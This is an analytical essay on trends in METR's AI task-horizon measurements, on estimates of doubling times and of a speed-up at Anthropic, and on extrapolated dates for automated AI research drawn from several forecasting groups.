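The original evidence that the trend sped up in 2024 came from six AI models, or seven in the latest version of METR's paper. That is too few models, from a single year, to distinguish a doubling time of four months from the older one of seven. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2023 to 2025 and excluded tasks lasting a few seconds, they got a doubling time of 172 days instead of 207, a difference within the margin of error.

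Doubling times can be estimated much more precisely with more AI models over a longer period. With 12 models spread over two years and a scatter of half a doubling around the trend, the 95% interval for a four-month doubling time narrows to 3.4–4.8 months. METR's January 2026 update had such data, and its 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was entirely below its estimate for the period since 2019.

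In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a test closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight curves to the results of AI models released up to a certain date, predicted the results of models released in the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. It ran the test on METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems.

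On the first three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several superexponential curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The test is good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't show whether the speed-up has finished.

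The WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would have been hard to detect.

The size and date of the break depend on the measure. Epoch AI estimated that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October. The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September. If the April date is accurate, their release cannot have started the acceleration in ECI, but a fitted break can easily be several months off. Epoch AI also found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models.

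Reasoning models could also have given horizons a temporary boost. Kwa and colleagues warned that training AI models to carry out long sequences of actions might produce a one-time gain, after which growth would slow again. A comment on *METR Time Horizons* described a similar pattern in the 80% horizons, which it said stagnated after GPT-4, rose rapidly, and returned to the earlier slope after o3. That reading relies on only a few AI models in each period, but if it is right, any doubling time that includes the rapid rise is too short for forecasting.

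### A further speed-up at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the public evidence for a speed-up comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI, and includes scores for unreleased AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about twofold, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

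*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) pointed out that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' AI models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought Anthropic's earlier figures might have been understated, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

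METR also had evidence it considered more informative than AECI, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders have to judge the speed-up mainly from AECI. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Task horizons don't clearly show the same speed-up. Their doubling time since 2023 has been 131 days. Shortening it by a factor of 1.4 would give 94 days, and a factor of 1.9 would give 69, but Kinniment and colleagues reported about 110. The comparison is rough because they used new tasks and AI models from several developers, and because the two doubling times may cover overlapping periods.

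Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier AI models, which makes it hard to tell whether the rate of progress changed or there was a one-off jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that the results for public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no change in the rate. Mowshowitz considered that explanation untenable once internal models were added, which also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

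A jump combined with a smaller speed-up still fits the scores well. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader of the assessment used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. One line jumps at Mythos and then has a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect Anthropic's research, makes it 1.69 times as steep.

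These two explanations differ only modestly. METR's faster trend is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 before the speed-up. A slope 1.63 times the old one is about 25 points a year, so with a jump of four points the two curves would be level after a year. Over the following two years they would separate by about eight points, or three to four months of progress at the faster rate. With a jump but no change of slope, the gap by then would be about 27 points, or nearly a year of progress.

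dprkay thought the speed-up had probably been about 1.5 for much of 2026 and had only recently reached 2. Steady growth in AECI corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, so a series of steeper and steeper lines would amount to a superexponential. But dprkay also warned that the error bars were large and that the apparent pattern could be noise.

Whether the speed-up continues depends partly on its cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that this acceleration could compound, because better AI would speed up the research that produces still better AI. The trend would then be superexponential. But Cotra also expected new ideas to become harder to find, so AI would have to help researchers more and more just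 to keep progress at its new rate. If the two effects balanced, the trend would break once and then return to steady exponential growth at the new rate.

A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of posts, gave the simpler explanation that the 2024 break in the best ECI scores was a break in OpenAI's scores. Anthropic's scores showed no break until late 2025. Each company's growth rate had about doubled once and was roughly steady before and after. On this account, Anthropic may have got the same boost from reasoning models a year later than OpenAI, and its break is no evidence that another will follow.

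This explanation also fits the smaller speed-up of 1.4 across all developers, because OpenAI's gain was already part of the earlier trend. It doesn't explain why Anthropic, which had released reasoning models well before October 2025, would have benefited so late. METR's redacted evidence might help settle this.

### Indices that disagree about a break

OpenAI's data on pretraining suggest a much sharper break. Pretraining is the stage in which an AI model learns to predict text, before it learns to solve problems through reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year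 since, about seven times as fast.

The sharp fall in perplexity could be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described an AI model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw called this explanation the null hypothesis to beat. If it is right, OpenAI has been catching up unusually fast, and perplexity should fall more slowly once the company has used up the backlog of research.

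ECI and MCI, an index METR introduced in November 2026, show no matching break. On December 5, METR proposed that AI models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning before an answer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

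We should expect some disagreement between the indices, because they measure different things. Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches AI models to write code and solve scientific problems. Reinforcement learning could therefore lengthen horizons without changing perplexity, and a sevenfold speed-up in perplexity doesn't imply that horizons will double seven times as fast.

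### Whether the curvature belongs to the scale

An exponential trend counts each doubling of human time as the same amount of progress. Going from one hour to two counts as much as going from 100 hours to 200, but the two steps may not require the same improvement in ability.

Suppose ability rises by one unit a month, and going from an 8-hour horizon to a 16-hour one takes four units. If each further doubling took 5% fewer units than the one before, horizons would grow superexponentially even though ability grew at a constant rate. This could happen if a month-long project required few skills that a week-long project did not. If long projects required many new skills, horizon growth could slow even though ability kept rising at the same rate.

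Kwa and colleagues noted that an AI able to complete at least half of all tasks that human experts can, however long, would have an infinite 50% horizon. It would not need infinite ability, only a success rate that stayed high enough as tasks got longer. If such a system is ever built, horizons will have grown faster than exponentially before then. But the argument does not establish when that would happen, and growth could still look exponential until shortly before.

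*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends the objection to other measures. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the assumptions of its statistical model, much as a 15-point difference in IQ need not mean the same difference in intelligence at every point on the scale. METR's horizons grow roughly exponentially with the total score on its tasks. The post also argues that the 2024 acceleration in both measures could be an artefact, because people design benchmarks in response to what current AI models can do. Simultaneous acceleration in the two measures is therefore weaker evidence of a real change than it would be if they were independent.

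The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes is an example of uneven steps. It probably explains little of the break on METR's chart, even though the leading AI models passed through it around 2024, when the trend seemed to steepen. Fithian's chart of estimated abilities, which involves no conversion to human time, looks nearly the same, so the conversion is unlikely to have caused the break. This doesn't prove that underlying ability accelerated, because the ability scale also relies on modelling assumptions.

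A horizon can be useful even if successive doublings are not equal steps in ability. Fithian emphasised that it expresses what an AI model can do in units people understand. A 16-hour horizon means the same thing however much harder it was to reach than an eight-hour one. Someone who wants to know when AI models will complete month-long tasks needs the date when the horizon reaches a month, and doesn't need a perfect scale of ability.

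The objection weakens the case for treating a straight line as the default. Even if ability improved steadily, the line would continue only if difficulty kept rising with the logarithm of the time humans need. METR's tasks take humans up to 30 hours, so they can't show whether this holds for tasks of several weeks. Fithian therefore recommended reading horizons alongside plots of how difficulty for AI models changes with human time, especially as test suites add longer tasks.

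## Extrapolating to dates for automated AI research

If the doubling time stays constant, the leading AI models reach a given horizon on this date:

crossing date = start date + D × log₂(H / h)

Here h is the horizon on the start date, H is the required horizon and D is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed.

Kinniment and colleagues give the latest figures, a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a work-month of 167 hours after 2.6 doublings, or 9.5 months, in early September 2027. It would reach a work-year of 2,000 hours after 6.2 doublings, or 22 months, around October 2028.

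Strictly, h should be the trend line's value on the start date, not the longest horizon measured. Record-holders tend to be above the line, partly through luck. If the AI model with the 27-hour horizon is half a doubling above the line, both dates move almost two months later.

### How far each input moves the date

An error in today's horizon moves every crossing date by the same amount. If the true horizon is half or twice 27 hours, the dates shift by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. Many of the errors in a single horizon therefore move them by only a few months. Choosing another reasonable curve changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5, which would shift the dates by two months. ErnestScribbler calculated a shared error in human times of a factor of 2.3, which would shift them by a little over four months.

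An error in the doubling time applies to every remaining doubling, so it shifts the projected date more for longer target horizons. If the doubling time is between 3 and 5 months, a task horizon of one work-month is 8 to 13 months away and a horizon of one work-year is 19 to 31 months away.

Making the required horizon ten times as long adds 3.3 doublings, or one year.

The shape of the trend hardly affects near dates but strongly affects distant ones. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing, but still put the median for human-level AI only three years away. The table gives the number of months from November 2026 to each target.

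| Trend from November 2026 | Work-month | Work-year | Ten work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time of 3.6 months | 9.5 | 22 | 34 |
| Each doubling 5% shorter than the last | 9.1 | 20 | 28 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 8.7 | 17 | 23 |
| Slowing to 7 months per doubling after a year | 9.5 | 32 | 55 |

Combining the errors requires assumptions about how likely each is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that today's horizon is within a factor of two of 27 hours, an 80% chance that the doubling time is between 3 and 5 months, and an 80% chance that the required horizon is between 200 and 20,000 hours. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 80% ranges are roughly as follows.

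| Uncertain inputs | Months from November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Today's horizon | 19 to 26 |
| Doubling time | 19 to 31 |
| Today's horizon and doubling time | 18 to 33 |
| Those two and the required horizon | 10 to 40 |
| All three and the shape of the trend | 10 to 46 |

The last row gives equal probability to a constant doubling time, doublings that each take 10% less time, and a slowdown after a year. Its range is September 2027 to September 2030. If we were certain about the required horizon and the shape of the trend, the range would be less than half as wide.

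Errors in today's horizon and the doubling time are probably not independent, because both estimates come from the same trend line. If the task suite favours the newest AI models, their measured horizons are too long and the estimated doubling time is too short. Both errors make the estimated crossing date too early.

### Published dates for month-long tasks

The formula reproduces the date of mid-2029 that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025 for a one-month horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025, so reaching one month would take 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at seven months each. The two-year interval around their date accounted for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, runs and AI models, but not for a change of trend. In its January 2026 note, METR still gave 2030 as the date on the long-run trend.

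Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) made a more recent extrapolation in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a paper about whether companies will build their own software instead of buying it. They fitted exponential trends to the TH1.1 horizons of up to 16 hours, and resampled the AI models 10,000 times to get a range of crossing dates. The doubling time was 129 days for AI models since 2023.

| Target | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
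|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours), 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Work-month, 50% success | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Work-month, 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Work-year, 80% success | January 2030 | August 2032 |

On the faster trend, 90% of the resamples had AI reaching a one-work-month horizon at 50% success between April 2027 and February 2028. Malo and colleagues acknowledged that this ten-month range omits the error from the choice of tasks. Two choices that the resampling holds fixed each shift the date by more than that. Starting the trend line in 2019 delays it by 14 months, and requiring 80% success delays it by 12.

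They also tested how well an older trend would have predicted later results. They fitted a line to the horizons of frontier models from before February 2025, when the first coding agents appeared, and compared it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, typically 3.6 times as long. Resampling the older models could not have revealed this error, because none of them came from the period of faster growth.

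Malo and colleagues' date of September 2027 matches the one calculated from Kinniment and colleagues' figures, but partly by coincidence. Malo and colleagues' trend line reaches 40 hours in December 2026, well above the 27 hours measured in November, but it has a longer doubling time, so the two differences roughly cancel at 167 hours.

### Which horizon would amount to automated research?

A date for month-long tasks is a date for automated research only if a month is the right horizon, and there is little agreement on what the right horizon is. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, tries to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said that it was unclear which horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon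 would. The project had earlier used 125 years. These are the crossing dates for several candidates, with a constant doubling time of 3.6 months:

| Required horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 1.6 | May 2027 |
| One work-month | 2.6 | September 2027 |
| One work-year | 6.2 | October 2028 |
| Ten work-years | 9.5 | September 2029 |
| 125 work-years | 13.2 | November 2030 |

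The best argument for a short requirement is that long projects consist of shorter ones. Cotra (Planned Obsolescence blog, 2026) pointed out that people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but routinely split a month-long software project. Very few year-long tasks seem to be as hard to split as an hour-long bug fix. In the extreme case, AI models that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some models managing and others carrying out the pieces.

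Cotra doubted that this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. The word "consistently" also makes the requirement stricter than 80 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, an 80% horizon of 80 hours means a 50% horizon of 400 hours. The trend reaches that in about 14 months instead of six.

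A colleague of Cotra's suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it. On tasks of up to 20 hours, a team is hardly faster than one person, but on a project of several person-years it is much faster. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, horizons measured in one person's time should start to grow faster than exponentially at about the lengths AI models have now reached. AI models would then reach the long horizons in the table sooner than the extrapolated dates.

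Other considerations favour a longer requirement, or suggest that a horizon is the wrong kind of requirement altogether. METR's January note listed several:

- Some work is worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.
- Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated. An AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take people longer to fix.
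- Most month-long human projects involve collaboration, but METR's tasks never involve a conversation with a person. A three-year horizon could mean working for three years with normal feedback from a manager or with none, and the tasks can't settle which.

A long horizon on one kind of task may also be weak evidence of ability at the rest of the job. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%. These forecasts are consistent if research depends on deciding what to try and judging whether it worked. AI models were weakest at this kind of work in METR's November tests.

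OpenAI has avoided the problem by setting goals in terms of jobs. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in those 18 months, from about three working days to four or five working months, which is much less than 125 years. But OpenAI did not derive its goal from a horizon, and people still set the intern's priorities and judge its results.

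### Forecasts that leave the horizon out

Because the required horizon is so uncertain, some forecasters now extrapolate other quantities. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the statistical model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It predicts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / E)^v)

E is effective compute, the computing power behind the best AI model multiplied by the efficiency of its software. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation rises with E. Raising f, the share of tasks AI can do, from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so this could be 4.5 to 67 times as much.

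The date when AI research is automated depends heavily on v. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, and that effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. By a rough calculation, if that growth continued, AI would go from 37.5%, the midpoint of that range, to 99% in three years (2029) if 1/v is 1.5, and in more than eight years (2034) if 1/v is 4.2. The full calculation also allows for automation speeding up research, slower growth in computing power after 2029, and further improvements becoming harder to find. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

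The calculation draws its eight inputs at random from ranges that Kwa described as educated guesses. The results therefore reflect uncertainty about the inputs, but not about the equations. Some assumptions are deliberately cautious, such as that AI never automates all of the work. Kwa nevertheless expected any reasonable calculation to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people choose to slow it down.

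Kwa left horizons out because of experience with the AI Futures Project's much larger statistical model, which has 33 inputs. One input sets how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. Changing that input alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to horizons, AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The forecasters preferred uplift, and their simplest version puts uplift minus one in place of the horizon in the crossing-date formula. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19)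 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

This target is much less uncertain than the required horizon. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full statistical model, delays the date by less than four months. The starting point is more uncertain. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower bound for current uplift, based on a METR study whose estimates METR thought were too low. Starting from 1.04 delays the date by nearly two years, while starting from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic employees reported in April would bring it forward by about eight months.

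### From *AI 2027* to 2027 again

The AI Futures Project's dates have changed a lot with its methods. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had superhuman coders, superhuman AI researchers and superintelligence arriving within months of one another in 2027. But FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline, thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

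In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back the project's forecast for full automation of coding by three to five years, largely because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was then late 2029. Three months later, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it was mid-2028.

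The August 2026 update changed the dates only slightly. Some of its forecasts were also widened by judgement. Brendan Halstead, for example, lowered the calculated 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% to allow for unknown problems with the method.

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

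Lifland and colleagues estimated the date using several methods. Extrapolating the quality of AI models' research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating the share of tasks automated at Anthropic gave late 2027. Employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028. The project's main statistical model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up due to AI. These dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several are based on the same recent data from Anthropic.

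Those data were unlikely under the project's own statistical model. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, and even the most aggressive set of inputs from August had given less than a 4% chance of that much by November. This suggests that the August ranges were too narrow, though METR's estimate could also be too high. Grendel1209 (2026) argued in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that a comparable speed-up should have been visible at OpenAI, whose AI models were not far behind. OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools had risen about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

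### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam found that METR-style 80% horizons were 33 to 41 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google, a gap of about five doublings. If forecasters should use the companies' horizons instead, the crossing dates move 18 or 19 months later at the November pace. The curve in *AI 2027* was even further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

Naam also gave a larger ratio for the best AI models of any company. Naam inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index that these models had a METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. But 26.7 hours looks much too long for an 80% horizon. The best 50% horizon is Kinniment and colleagues' 27 hours, and METR's 80% horizons have been 4 to 10 times shorter than its 50% horizons. The best 80% horizon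 was therefore probably between 3 and 7 hours, which would be 13 to 34 times OpenAI's figure.

Naam listed three objections in an addendum, including that the index is unsuitable and that Anthropic might be far ahead. An Anthropic lead can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse in OpenAI's offices than their benchmark scores suggest, but it would matter for dates, because the date depends on when the first company automates research. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

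The third objection was that some real tasks are impossible, for instance because the AI lacks access to a file it needs. Impossible tasks affect an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. If a tenth of tasks are impossible, an AI model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of about 0.66, this shortens its 80% horizon by about 65% and its 50% horizon by about 30%. If more than a fifth are impossible, no AI model can reach 80% overall, so the 80% horizon is zero.

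The figures that OpenAI published in November make it possible to look at the 50% horizon as well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported how often OpenAI's coding agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the two October figures has a slope of 0.66, close to Opus 4.6's slope on METR's tasks. The curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, not far from the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times as long, a gap equivalent to 13 months of horizon growth. Part of this gap must come from comparing OpenAI's agents with the best public AI model.

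OpenAI's measure is also stricter than METR's in that a task doesn't count as finished unaided if a researcher steps in, even if the agent would have succeeded alone. The agents' estimated success rate also varied greatly with the kind of work. It was 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that runs a finished AI model for users.

Naam's more worrying claim was that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has lengthened slowly. The same four percentages show how much the growth of the gap depends on the slope. The curve for March has a slope of 1.0, a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. From March to October the 80% horizon therefore rose by about 30%, while the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, doubling every five months.

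Two data points are too few to estimate a separate slope for each month. With the common slope of 0.84 from METR's data, the rise in the success rates amounts to two doublings in seven months, or one every three and a half months, which is almost exactly METR's pace. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded percentages and the mix of tasks given to the agents may have changed over those months. Still, OpenAI's figures are better evidence that internal horizons are short than that they are growing slowly.

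### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts of task horizons have missed in both directions. *AI 2027* forecast growth that was too fast. In August 2025, a reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the scenario's superexponential curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026, and the best AI model that Malo and colleagues included, from April 2026, had one of 3.1 hours. The AI Futures Project itself estimated in August that overall AI progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

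Greenblatt had also seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short of that. Malo and colleagues' test showed that forecasters who extended the older, slower trend predicted horizons that were too short.

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 is the easiest to compare with a measurement, because it gave a range in hours. In January, Cotra forecast a median task horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher median because growth might have sped up. In March, after Opus 4.6's result, Cotra guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure them.

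In November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, which makes the January forecast look very accurate and the March revision look almost two doublings too high.

But the 27 hours comes from the new, harder tasks, and Cotra's revision was about the sort of software tasks in METR's suite at the time. On that suite, TH1.1, the longest horizon was 17.4 hours, for an AI model released in April. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months after that, the longest would have been around 70 hours by late November. Compared with that estimate, the January forecast was far too low and the March revision was only half a doubling too high.

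The 17.4 hours and the 27 hours can't both be accurate points on one trend with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The new tasks may give shorter horizons for the same AI model. The 17.4 hours may have been too long, since METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable on the suite used for that estimate. Or growth may have slowed after April. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the update that introduced that suite, changed no model's horizon by more than a factor of 2.4. The new tasks would have to change the horizon by a slightly larger factor, about 2.6, to explain a gap between 27 and 70 hours.

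The same ambiguity affects the dates when the trend reaches a given horizon. If the leading AI models have a horizon of 70 hours on the kind of task that matters for research, the trend reaches one work-month in April 2027 instead of September.
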